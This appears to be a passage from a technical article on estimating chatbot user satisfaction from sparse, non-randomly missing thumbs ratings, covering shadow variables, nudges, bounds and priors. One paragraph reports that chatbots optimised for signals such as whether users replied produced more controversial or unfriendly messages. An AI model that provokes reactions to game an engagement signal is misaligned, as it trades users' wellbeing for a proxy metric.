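The solution is w₁ = 100 and w₀ = 12.5, the inverses of the 1% and 8% rating rates. The 8,000 thumbs up then represent 800,000 satisfied users, again 80%. Weighting and the bridge function always agree when satisfaction and Z each take two values. They can differ on richer data, because weighting requires a model of how people decide to rate, while a bridge function requires a model of how Z responds to satisfaction.

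### Evaluating policies when rewards are missing not at random

Wei and colleagues use bridge functions to evaluate a policy that makes several decisions in a row. At each step the policy receives a state, such as a patient's test results, and chooses an action, which leads to a new state and a reward that may be missing. The next state serves as the shadow variable, so the method needs no extra data. Exclusion then means that, given the current state, action and reward, later states are independent of whether the reward was recorded.

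They prove that bridge functions exist and determine the new policy's value if exclusion, relevance, completeness and a few technical conditions hold, and every reward has some chance of being seen and some chance of being missed. The method learns b from the steps with a recorded reward, fills in the missing rewards, and works backwards from the last step to add up the expected rewards.

In simulations with 64 to 2,048 sequences and about 20%, 40% or 80% of rewards missing, the method had the lowest average squared error of the five tested. The error of a method that ignored the missing rewards stopped shrinking as the sample grew.

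The team also used records of 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays. The reward was the four-hour improvement in a patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure. All rewards were known, so the researchers hid some and compared each method's estimate with the estimate from complete data. Their method had the smallest bias at every rate of missingness from 20% to 80%. But this was an easy case for a shadow variable, because the states include the SOFA score and two successive states therefore reveal the hidden reward exactly. A user's next message reveals much less about satisfaction.

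Wang and colleagues study off-policy evaluation when people drop out. The next state goes missing along with the reward, so they can't use it as the shadow variable and need one from before the decision. They model the chance of dropping out as a function of the reward and the states, estimate that model with equations like the two above, and weight the remaining records by the inverse of the chance of staying.

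They prove that ignoring incomplete records gives the right value in large samples if the data are missing at random, but can give the wrong one otherwise. The weighted estimate converges to the true value if the dropout model has the right form, the shadow variable is valid and everyone has some minimum chance of staying. In a simulation with 1,000 sequences of ten steps, weighting cut the average error from 0.61 to 0.02. The unweighted method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 sequences but only 82% with 1,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

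Wang and colleagues also analysed sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, about 72% of whom lacked a complete 48-hour record. They focused on patients who left intensive care early, presumably because they were doing well. The shadow variable was the patient's previous score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Weighting barely changed the estimated value of the treatment doctors normally gave, from 2.36 to 2.38 with a standard error of about 0.33. Because the true value is unknown, the researchers also removed data from 4,490 complete records using their own rule. The estimate was 1.08 on the complete records, 0.50 after the removal and 0.99 with weighting. The standard errors were large, but weighting also brought the estimates for three other policies closer to their complete-data values.

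In both medical tests, the researchers chose which data to hide. The results show that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but provide little evidence about whether those assumptions hold when data go missing naturally.

### Does the next message qualify?

Neither study involves a chatbot, so applying them to chat logs is an inference. Its weak point is the exclusion assumption. Talkative users may both write more messages and rate more answers. Talkativeness (U) would then be a common cause of Z and S, and conditioning on satisfaction would leave the path Z ← U → S open.

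Suppose half of all users are talkative, regardless of satisfaction, and talkative users rate three times as often as quiet ones. Suppose also that 80% of talkative satisfied users and 40% of quiet satisfied users move on to a new task, compared with 15% of talkative dissatisfied users and 5% of quiet dissatisfied users. Across all users, the rates still average 60% for the satisfied and 10% for the dissatisfied. But talkative users supply three quarters of the ratings, so the rates among raters are 70% and 12.5%. The equation then gives q = 65% instead of 80%, which is much closer than the raw approval rate of 33% but still a large error. If the log includes a good measure of talkativeness, such as how many messages the user wrote in earlier conversations, the operator can solve the equation separately for each group and get 80% again.

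Complaints in text may also replace the thumbs-down. Someone who has just typed "that's wrong, try again" has little reason to press a button as well. Suppose half of the dissatisfied users complain in writing and 2% of those rate, while 14% of the other dissatisfied users rate. The overall rating rate among dissatisfied users is still 8%. None of the complainers move on, and a fifth of the others do, so 10% of all dissatisfied users move on but 17.5% of dissatisfied raters do. The estimated share of satisfied users becomes 76%, when the true share is 80%. The error is small because only a fifth of users are dissatisfied. An equal mistake in the move-on rate for satisfied users would matter four times as much.

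People who close the app right after reading an answer create another direct link between Z and S, because they don't start a new task and usually don't leave a rating. Strength of feeling can also keep Z and S related among dissatisfied users. A furious user and a mildly disappointed one both count as dissatisfied, but the furious user is probably more likely to rate and less likely to move on calmly. A finer measure of satisfaction would help, but it would also need a shadow variable with more values.

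The operator has to estimate separately for each model how often satisfied and dissatisfied users move on to a new task. Suppose a new model ends every answer with a question, so that only 45% of its satisfied users move on, while the rate for dissatisfied users stays at 10%. If 80% of users are satisfied, 38% of all users move on. An operator who assumed the old model's rates of 60% and 10% would conclude that only 56% were satisfied.

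The best evidence for exclusion in a similar setting comes from Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*. They had language models read customer-service dialogues and produce measurements such as a predicted satisfaction score. Given a customer's actual rating, these measurements added little or nothing to predictions of whether the customer would submit it. The experiments combined real dialogues with simulated elements, so they are weaker evidence than a log in which all the choices were real. Chen and colleagues use the term weak shadow variable for a measurement that satisfies exclusion but not necessarily completeness. They use such a measurement to calculate a range for average satisfaction instead of a single number. In their experiments the range was about 89% narrower than without the measurements.

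### How noisy follow-up messages are

A program has to classify the next message before anyone can use it as Z. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this on two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as positive, negative or no feedback. Two of them labelled about half the conversations independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels for only 55% of messages. When it only had to detect whether a message contained any feedback, it found 36% of the messages that did.

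Judging a whole exchange may be harder than labelling a message. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's usage study, reports a kappa of just 0.13 between people who judged interaction quality.

Random misreading doesn't bias the shadow-variable estimate as long as it affects raters and non-raters alike. If a classifier gets 20% of messages wrong in each direction, the rates of apparently moving on become 56% for satisfied raters, 26% for dissatisfied raters and 50% for everyone, and the equation still gives 80%. The estimate is less precise, though, with the standard error rising from about 0.9 to 1.5 points for the million conversations in the table.

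Training a model on the same labels is riskier, because each error then rewards or penalises a particular response. Liu and colleagues trained models to produce responses like those followed by positive feedback more often, and responses like those followed by negative feedback less often. On a benchmark of difficult questions, a Vicuna model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS feedback, while a Mistral model's rose from −19.0 to 11.7 after training on WildChat feedback.

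They also found that users rarely express praise, and that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were congratulating the chatbot for answering a harmful request. Such praise may accurately reflect satisfaction, so it doesn't invalidate a shadow variable, but it is a poor training target. Some of it was meant to encourage the chatbot to go further, so its wording reflects that aim as well as the user's satisfaction.

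An operator should also avoid training on the variable that serves as Z, because once a model learns to provoke a reaction, that reaction becomes a weaker sign of satisfaction. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) optimised chatbots for signals such as whether the user replied, and the share of controversial or unfriendly messages tended to rise. The "replied" signal produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because provocation gets replies.

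### When the shadow variable is weak

The usefulness of the estimate depends on how strong the variable's relevance is, although textbook conditions require only that it be relevant. If 30% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied users moved on, the equation would still have one solution. But because the rates would differ by 5 points instead of 50, any sampling error in them would affect the estimate ten times as much. With a million conversations, the standard error would be about 8 points.

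Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, simulated this problem with correlations from 0.05 to 0.5 between the shadow variable and the part of the outcome it tracks. With a correlation of 0.05 and 500 cases, one shadow-variable method had a typical error of 0.73, higher than the 0.50 from ignoring the missing cases. With a correlation of 0.5 and 8,000 cases, the method's error fell to 0.025.

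A weak Z also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. At a correlation of 0.05, ordinary 95% intervals for how strongly the outcome affects missingness contained the true value only 90% to 92% of the time. A more robust method achieved 95%, but in more than nine out of ten runs its interval had no limit on at least one side. An unbounded interval is appropriate when the data contain almost no information. Bücker recommends checking how much Z improves predictions of the outcome among people whose outcome is known, and requiring a chi-squared statistic of at least 10 per degree of freedom.

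A 2013 study of bank loans, co-written by Bücker, shows what happens without that check. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and could observe repayment only for those applicants. The study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because it hardly predicted acceptance, but it hardly predicted default either, with a statistic of 0.33. None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked, and Bücker found no usable shadow variable in data on 1.8 million applications to the online lender Lending Club.

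Lenders select on whatever they think predicts repayment, so a relevant characteristic is bound to affect selection. A chat user deciding whether to rate, by contrast, already knows how satisfied they are and doesn't need to predict it, so a relevant variable can more plausibly satisfy exclusion.

The bank example also shows why an analyst shouldn't search for a variable that is unrelated to rating. In World 1, 1.3% of users who moved on left a rating, compared with 3.5% of the others, even though exclusion holds exactly. Z is related to rating because both depend on satisfaction. Bücker's simulations show the same pattern, which is stronger when the shadow variable is more relevant. The log therefore can't confirm exclusion, so the analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how people use the product.

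### The response as a shadow variable

In a randomised test, the response itself can be the shadow variable if it affects rating only through satisfaction and no unrecorded trait affects both. In the log-odds example, response a received 80 thumbs up and 160 down from 10,000 users, and response b 60 up and 320 down. If a thumbs-up stands for the same number of users in both groups, and a thumbs-down does too, then

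80w₁ + 160w₀ = 10,000

60w₁ + 320w₀ = 10,000.

The weights are again 100 and 12.5, which gives the correct satisfaction rates of 80% and 60%, not just the odds ratio.

This assumption is much stronger than the one needed for the odds ratio. The odds ratio is still correct if a response makes everyone rate half as often, but this calculation requires the rating rates themselves to be equal across responses. In the earlier example of a worse model with better ratings, the old model received 80 thumbs up and 160 down, and the new one received 140 up and 60 down. The calculation gives 45% satisfaction for the old model and 80% for the new one, but the true figures were 80% and 70%. It fails because the new model changed how readily people rate.

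### A randomised nudge to rate

An instrument changes who rates without affecting satisfaction. An operator can create one by showing a randomly chosen half of users a more prominent request for feedback. In the graph, the nudge N has an arrow into S and no other arrows, so X and A d-separate it from R. Random assignment guarantees that N has no common causes with satisfaction, but the request can still affect satisfaction by annoying people or putting them in a more generous mood.

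Suppose 80% of users are satisfied in both groups, and the nudge adds 10 percentage points to everybody's chance of rating.

| Per 100,000 users | No nudge | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who rate | 1% | 11% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 8% | 18% |
| Thumbs up | 800 | 8,800 |
| Thumbs down | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Approval among raters | 33% | 71% |

The jump in approval is itself evidence that rating depends on satisfaction or on traits that shape it, since otherwise both groups of raters would have the same approval rate apart from chance. A nudge that leaves satisfaction unchanged can therefore refute the claim that ratings are missing at random, which the log of ordinary ratings can't do. But an unchanged approval rate wouldn't confirm that claim. A nudge that triples the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users alike leaves approval among raters the same, however biased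 that figure is.

We can also use the nudge to identify satisfaction among the people it persuades to rate, provided it doesn't discourage anyone from rating. The nudged group has 8,000 more thumbs up and 2,000 more thumbs down, so 80% of the people who rated because of the nudge were satisfied. We can't yet apply this result to the 87,600 users who stayed silent despite the nudge.

To estimate the share of all users who are satisfied, the operator needs an assumption about how the nudge works, because there are five unknowns (that share, plus the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users in each group) but only four independent counts. One sufficient assumption is that the nudge raises the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users by the same number of percentage points. The users it persuades are then representative of all users, and the estimate is 80%, which is correct here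 because the example was built with that assumption.

It sounds equally reasonable to assume that the nudge multiplies the odds of rating by the same factor for both kinds of user. Applied to the same counts, this assumption implies that 96% of users are satisfied and that 89% of the dissatisfied 4% rate when nudged. This scenario fits all four counts exactly, though it may seem far-fetched. A binary shadow variable needs no such assumption when R is binary, so it can achieve more than an instrument if exclusion is credible. An instrument's advantage is that the operator can create it by randomisation.

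A stronger nudge makes the estimate depend less on assumptions, because more people rate. If everyone in the nudged group rated, their approval rate would be the estimate.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's 1979 model gets from the raters to everyone by assuming a particular distribution. It fits most naturally with a numerical score, such as satisfaction from 0 to 100. Each user has a score and a willingness to rate, and rates if that willingness is above a threshold. Both are normally distributed and they may be correlated. The average score among raters is then

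μ + c · λ(p),

where μ is the average among all users, p is the share who rate, and c is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores. The term λ(p), known as the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of the top share p of a standard normal distribution. The top 1% average 2.67 and the top 10% average 1.75. If everyone rates, λ is 0.

Suppose 1% of users rate without a nudge and give an average score of 43.3, while 10% rate with a nudge and give 52.5. The score rises by 9.2 points as λ falls by 0.92, so c is −10. The average among all users is therefore 52.5 + 10 × 1.75 = 70.

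When the data include many prompts and user traits, an analyst first uses all conversations to fit a model of who leaves a rating and calculates λ for each conversation. The analyst then regresses the observed scores on λ and the features that affect satisfaction. For thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, a variant of the model treats satisfaction as a second hidden quantity with its own threshold.

The result of 70 depends on the shape of the normal distribution far beyond the data, because the calculation extends a line from 10% participation to 100%. If willingness to rate instead follows a logistic distribution, which looks similar but has heavier tails, and average scores still change linearly with willingness, the same two averages give 65. A uniform distribution gives about 144, which the operator could rule out because the scale ends at 100. But the operator can't tell from two groups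 of raters whether 65 or 70 is right.

In Heckman's application to women's wages, the number of children can serve as an instrument if it affects whether women work but not what they could earn. Without an instrument, the model depends even more on normality. λ then varies only with traits and responses that may also affect satisfaction, so the analyst can separate their influence on satisfaction from selection only because λ is a curve and the rest of the regression is assumed to be a straight line. Even specifying a distribution isn't always enough. Miao and colleagues point to cases where the outcome is normal and the chance of observing it follows a logistic curve, yet two different sets of parameters produce the same data.

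## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and priors on rating behaviour

Many logs contain no set of variables that explains who rates, no credible shadow variable and no instrument. The operator can still work out which satisfaction rates are compatible with the log, and how much each assumption about rating behaviour narrows their range.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 0.8% of conversations have a thumbs-up, 1.6% have a thumbs-down and 97.6% have no rating. If every silent user was dissatisfied, only 0.8% of users were satisfied. If every silent user was satisfied, the figure is 0.8% + 97.6% = 98.4%. Every value in between fits the log equally well. In general,

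P(thumbs-up) ≤ V ≤ P(thumbs-up) + P(no rating),

so the width of the range is the share of conversations without a rating. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow it. As the economist Charles Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a larger sample also contains more missing outcomes.

For star ratings, the width of the bounds is the share of ratings that are missing multiplied by the range of the scale. In the customer-service tests by Chen and colleagues, the average width was 2.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which implies that about half of the ratings were missing. If 97.6% were missing, the width would be 3.9 points out of a possible 4.

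Researchers have long been reluctant to use such wide ranges. In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis for surveys in which some people don't answer, but Cochran later judged the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Manski, who began the formal study of these bounds in 1989, thinks researchers should accept a wide range as a correct account of what the data show, and then ask which further assumptions they can defend.

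For a difference between two models in an A/B test, the lower bound combines the worst case for the new model with the best case for the old one. Let u and d be the shares of conversations with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under the old model, and u′ and d′ the same shares under the new one. Then

u′ + d − 1 ≤ Δ ≤ 1 − u − d′,

and the width is the sum of the two silent shares. Suppose the old model gets 80 thumbs up and 160 down from 10,000 users, and the new one gets 140 up and 60 down. Δ could be anything from −97 to +99 percentage points. The range can exclude zero only if the two models' rating rates add up to more than 100%, so with optional buttons it will almost never show which model is better. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on treatment effects often include zero as well.

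Without an A/B test, the operator must also allow for responses that the old model never gave. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assigns these responses the lowest possible outcome to get a lower bound and the highest to get an upper bound. If the new model answers with a table 10% of the time and the old one never did, satisfaction with the new model is uncertain by 10 points even if everybody rates.

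The bounds are much more useful for a change that affects few answers. If a new rule alters 2% of answers and leaves the rest unchanged, Δ must lie between −2 and +2 points, even with no ratings.

The operator can also replace the extremes of 0% and 100% with tighter limits on the missing outcomes, as *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) does. If between 40% and 95% of silent users are satisfied, the range for the first log shrinks to between 40% and 94%. But when nearly everybody is silent, the assumed limits almost entirely determine the result.

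### Limits on the rating-rate ratio

It is often easier to reason about what makes people press a button than about how satisfied the silent users are. The rating-rate ratio κ, the rating rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied ones, expresses this in one number. As the log-odds calculation showed, the odds among raters are the true odds divided by κ, so

true odds = rated odds × κ.

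If a third of ratings are positive, the rated odds are 0.5.

| κ | True odds | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 10 | 5 | 83% |

An operator who is confident that κ lies between 1 and 10 can therefore report that between 33% and 83% of users are satisfied. Varying an unknown quantity over a plausible range in this way is called a sensitivity analysis. The worst-case bounds place no assumed limit on κ. For the log above, they correspond to values of κ from about 1/62 to 123, because outside that range one group would have to rate more than 100% of the time.

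The equation holds for any causal graph, whether satisfaction itself affects rating or a hidden trait affects both, because κ only compares the average rating rates of two groups. In the subscription example, κ is 1 among subscribers and 1 among non-subscribers, but 1.6 across all users, only because subscribers are harder to please and more likely to rate. An operator can therefore adjust for recorded variables first and use κ for whatever selection remains. If κ were between 1 and 3 among both subscribers and non-subscribers, satisfaction would be between 75% and 90%.

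Aronow and Lee's more general method limits how much the chance of being in the sample can vary between any two people. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) applies it to 847 Aymara students in Chile who averaged 502 on a university admission test in mathematics. If some students were up to nine times as likely as others to take the test, the average for all Aymara students could be between 410 and 591. Assuming that the full distribution of scores is symmetric narrows the range to between 426 and 578. Assumptions about shape could help with satisfaction scores from 0 to 100, but not with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, whose distribution has no shape to constrain. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) instead narrows the range with outside facts, such as the response rate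 and the population averages of other variables.

Sensitivity analysis can also relax the exclusion assumption behind a shadow variable. Chen and colleagues assume that, among equally satisfied users, the odds of staying silent vary with the shadow variable by at most a stated factor. A factor of 1 means that exclusion holds exactly, and larger factors give wider ranges. The operator can then see how large the factor would have to be before a conclusion changes.

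### Which way κ points

A range from 1 to 10 for κ assumes that dissatisfied users rate at least as often as satisfied ones. On eBay, satisfied users seem to rate more often. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins. Buyers left comments on 68% of them, and 99% of those comments were positive. They estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. If all dissatisfied buyers who commented left neutral or negative comments, satisfied buyers were about 26 times as likely to comment, which makes κ about 0.04.

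Dellarocas and Wood could estimate this because buyers and sellers rate each other. They fitted a model to the frequencies of 25 feedback patterns, including the 12% of auctions where neither side left feedback. Their method doesn't work on a chatbot log, which has only one side's ratings. Chatbot users also don't have to fear a bad rating in return, which is one likely reason for the silence in the auctions. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) also describes eBay buyers as less willing to rate after a bad experience. The direction of κ evidently depends on what people gain or risk by rating, so an operator needs evidence from its own feedback channel.

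### How far κ would have to change

For two models, dividing one κ equation by the other gives

true odds ratio = rated odds ratio × κ′/κ,

where κ′ is the ratio under the new model. The A/B test above has the same counts as the earlier example of a worse model with better ratings. The share of positive ratings rises from 33% to 70%, and the gain is real only if κ fell by less than a factor of 4.67. If κ was 8 under the old model, the break-even value for the new one is 1.71.

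The operator can report how the conclusion depends on each assumption, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends.

| Assumption | Satisfied with the old model | Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 98.4% | −97 to +99 |
| κ is between 1 and 10 under each model | 33% to 83% | −13 to +63 |
| Also, κ differs between the models by at most a factor of 2 | 33% to 83% | +9 to +49 |
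| κ is the same under both models, between 1 and 10 | 33% to 83% | +13 to +37 |
| κ is 1 under both models | 33% | +37 |

Stronger assumptions in such a table give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Here the third row is the first with assumptions strong enough to show which model is better. The range for the old model is no narrower in that row, because the sign of Δ depends on how much κ changed, not on its level. An operator comparing models should therefore look for anything in the new model that could change who rates.

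If the main worry is a hidden trait, the operator may find it easier to state how strongly the trait is related to satisfaction and to whether a user leaves a rating. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (2018) gives simple formulas that turn these strengths into a limit on the error in a risk ratio, here one model's satisfaction rate divided by the other's.

### A simulation with informed priors

Setting a range for κ excludes every value outside it without saying which values inside are more likely. A Bayesian analysis instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value seems before the data are examined. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this approach on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with four responses each. They counted a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They then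 used software to group the prompts into 18 topics.

For each topic, the simulator drew a rating rate for satisfied users, uniformly between 2% and 12%, and a value of κ between 1 and 10. Within each topic, the log again gives only two statistics for three unknowns, and the methods differ mainly in how they make up for the missing third statistic.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
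| Raw approval rate | 26% | |
| Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | 38% | |
| Averaging over topics, with equal rating rates within each | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| The same two rating rates in every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| One satisfaction rate and two rating rates, ignoring topics | 37% | 19% to 59% |
| Separate rating rates for each topic, weak priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Separate rating rates for each topic, informed priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

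The fourth method shows that a false assumption can produce a precise but wrong estimate. It assumes that the two rating rates are the same for every topic, which leaves 20 unknowns and 36 statistics, so the data determine the estimate. But κ varied between topics, and the estimate is 22 points too high, with an interval only 3 points wide.

The informed priors concern only rating behaviour, and the prior on satisfaction stays vague. One informed prior centres the rating rate of satisfied users on 7%, and the other centres κ on 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation range from about 1.4 to 4.6. When the researchers set the maximum κ to 1, 3, 10 and 30, the errors of this method were 12.5, 4.4, 7.7 and 12.9 points, while the error of the raw approval rate grew from 2.5 to 43 points. With a maximum of 1, there is no selection on satisfaction within topics, and the informed priors make the estimate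 worse because they centre κ on 2.5. With a maximum of 30, the simulator's formula gives dissatisfied users an impossible rating rate of over 100% for about a fifth of topics, so the simulated selection is weaker than that maximum implies.

The researchers repeated the main test 50 times with new rating rates and new choices about who rates. The informed model's 95% interval contained the true value every time, while the topic-averaging method's interval never did. However, the informed model's interval was typically 40 points wide, and the true value was always 62.5% because the responses and labels stayed the same. An interval that wide and roughly in the middle of the scale would contain 62.5% even if it hardly depended on the data. Repeating the test with a system that satisfies 90% of users would be more informative.

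### Where the priors come from

The priors are close to the simulator's settings. Satisfied users in the simulation rate 7% of the time on average, which is the centre of the first prior, and Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated that figure on data from the simulator. That figure is almost enough to recover the true satisfaction rate. In the main test, 16.7% of conversations had a rating and 26.2% of those ratings were positive, so about 4.37% of all conversations had a thumbs-up. Dividing this by 7% gives a satisfaction rate of 62%, which is very close to the true value. Assuming that satisfied users rate 5% of the time would instead give 87%, and assuming 10% would give 44%.

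The prior on κ is also centred near the simulator's median of about 3.2. Its centre is slightly below that median, which may help explain why the estimate was below the true value in 45 of the 50 trials.

An operator with a real log has no simulator to calibrate on. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading the priors off a dashboard, but a dashboard shows ratings and not satisfaction. If q is the true satisfaction rate, then

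thumbs down / thumbs up = κ × (1 − q)/q.

To get κ from this, the operator needs q, the very quantity in question. Morandi and Viswanathan propose assuming that q is about 50%, which makes κ equal to the number of thumbs down per thumbs-up. Putting this value into the κ equation gives

true odds = (thumbs up / thumbs down) × (thumbs down / thumbs up) = 1.

The estimate at the centre of the prior is therefore 50% whatever the log contains. In the A/B test above, the recipe sets κ to 2 for the old model and 0.43 for the new one, so the estimated share of satisfied users is 50% for both.

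Morandi and Viswanathan deny that this is circular. They argue that with two thumbs down per thumbs-up, any satisfaction rate between 30% and 70% implies a κ between 0.9 and 4.7, well within one standard deviation of the prior. But one standard deviation around a centre of 2 runs only from 1.1 to 3.6, so both ends of their range fall outside it. The 70% limit also excludes the live system they cite, where 34% of ratings were positive but an estimated 83% of conversations were satisfactory. Those figures require a κ above 9, while the recipe would centre the prior on 1.9.

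They also mention unnamed industry surveys in which negative feedback is 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive feedback. This is again a ratio of ratings, so it isn't an estimate of κ. Their advice to keep the same priors for new model versions, as long as the buttons don't change, is risky too. It assumes that a new model doesn't change rating behaviour, and the sign of Δ can depend on whether it does.

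More data can't replace a well-founded prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes identify, in the Bayesian sense, a parameter that the data alone don't identify. More commonly, as the data grow, the posterior (the distribution after accounting for the data) concentrates on the whole set of values that fit the data, according to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012). Within that set, the prior still determines which values look likely. A million more ratings would leave the uncertainty about κ in place, although Morandi and Viswanathan write that only more data could narrow their interval. Adding topics could even make the interval misleadingly narrow, because the model draws each topic's κ independently around a fixed centre. Errors in different topics therefore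 tend to cancel out, whereas a wrong centre would shift all of them in the same direction.

The experiment is also limited because its clustering step discarded 49% of the conversations. Even if an operator knew that exactly 62.5% of the remaining conversations were satisfactory, the worst-case range for the satisfactory share of the whole log would be 32% to 81%. Another limitation is that the labels are GPT-4's scores, not users' verdicts. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that such scores have known biases, such as length bias, and say their test is of recovering those scores, not human satisfaction.

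The sensible use of such a model is the check they recommend, varying the centres of the priors to see whether the conclusion still holds. Used this way, the model provides a sensitivity analysis that also accounts for topics and sampling error.

### Choosing between models without a single estimate

An operator may have to choose a model while Δ is still uncertain. If a prior on κ is credible, the operator can choose the model with the higher expected satisfaction. Manski describes two rules for choosing without a credible prior. Under the maximin rule, the operator chooses the model with the better worst case. Under the minimax-regret rule, the operator chooses the model whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest.

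With κ between 1 and 10 under each model, satisfaction is between 33% and 83% for the old model and between 70% and 96% for the new one. The new model is the better choice under maximin, because its lowest possible satisfaction is 70%, compared with 33% for the old model. It is also the better choice under minimax regret, because switching could lower satisfaction by at most 13 points, while staying with the old model could mean missing a gain of up to 63 points.

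Under minimax regret, an operator who can split the traffic should use both models. The new model's share should be the largest possible loss from staying with the old model, divided by the sum of that loss and the largest possible loss from switching. Here that is 63/(63 + 13), or about 82%, which limits the possible loss to 11 points. With no assumptions about κ, the same rule would send almost exactly half the traffic to each model.

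## Collecting ratings by design and checking the graph

An operator can decide which users to ask for ratings and how to ask them, rather than rely on the ratings that users volunteer. This removes arrows into the rating indicator S instead of correcting for them afterwards.

### Asking at random

If the app picks conversations by lottery and everyone it asks answers, no arrows point to S, as in the first of the six rating graphs. Statisticians call the conversations picked this way a probability sample, because every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) recommends such samples for evaluating deployed AI systems, where conversations often reach a human grader only because of a complaint or a flag.

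With 5,000 random ratings for each of two policies and about 70% of users satisfied, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 5,000) = 0.0092,

or about 0.9 percentage points. A test of this size would detect a true change of 2.6 points about 80% of the time.

Collecting more volunteered ratings doesn't make them reliable. Suppose both policies satisfy 70% of users, but dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones under the old policy and only 1.5 times as likely under the new one. Approval among raters is then 54% for the old policy and 61% for the new one, a gap of 7 points even though both policies satisfy the same share of users.

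| Ratings per policy | Standard error of the difference | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 random | 7.0 points | 0 | 7.0 points |
| 5,000 random | 0.9 points | 0 | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 volunteered | 1.0 points | 7.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 500,000 volunteered | 0.1 points | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |

In this example, 85 random ratings are as accurate as half a million volunteered ones.

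Kawano and colleagues show the same effect with PRISM, a public data set in which people received responses from several language models, rated each one from 1 to 100, and chose which to continue with. The researchers drew samples that included rejected responses at about twice the rate of chosen ones. Their figures imply that the average rating in such a sample is almost 4 points too low. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

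The main drawback of random solicitation is that it interrupts users. If the app asks only 1% of users, it needs 500,000 conversations per policy to get 5,000 ratings, even if everyone answers. The question may also annoy people and lower the satisfaction it is meant to measure. Because the app chooses whom to ask at random, the operator can check for some of this harm by comparing the return rates of users who were asked and users who weren't.

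Some products already have much of what this requires. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code describes a session survey that can be set to appear with a probability between 0 and 1. But users can turn the survey off, and certain privacy settings also disable it, so people who care about privacy are probably under-represented. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes surveys for business customers in which administrators choose who sees the questions. Unless they choose at random, their choice adds a new arrow into S.

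### Following up people who don't answer

Suppose 40% of the users who see the question answer it, and 70% of those who answer are satisfied. Satisfaction among everyone asked could be anywhere from 28%, if all the users who didn't answer are dissatisfied, to 88%, if they are all satisfied. If we assume that dissatisfied users are between half and twice as likely to answer as satisfied ones, the range is still 54% to 82%. Without that assumption, if two policies both had these results, the difference between their satisfaction rates could be anywhere from −60 to +60 points.

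The operator can narrow these ranges by drawing a second random sample from the people who didn't answer and trying harder to reach them. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) describes this design for cases where missingness may depend on the outcome. Suppose the operator asks 12,500 users, and 5,000 answer, of whom 70% are satisfied. It then emails a random 500 of the other 7,500 and offers them a small payment. If all 500 answer and 60% of them are satisfied, the estimate for everyone is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 60% = 64%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. If only 400 answer, with the same share satisfied, the 100 who don't answer represent 12% of users, and the worst-case range is 57% to 69%.

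*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) explains that the follow-up should preferably use a different method of contact, because whatever stopped people from answering the first time may stop them again, and that it must give every group of non-responders some chance of selection. An email follow-up, for instance, provides no data on users who never gave an email address.

### Paid and compulsory ratings

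Paying people gets more of them to answer but doesn't always reduce bias. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a survey about work during Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online, and randomly varied their chance of receiving a prepaid card worth $110 for taking part. Participation in the online survey was 46% among people offered nothing and 52% among those with the best chances. Government records showed the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including those who never answered.

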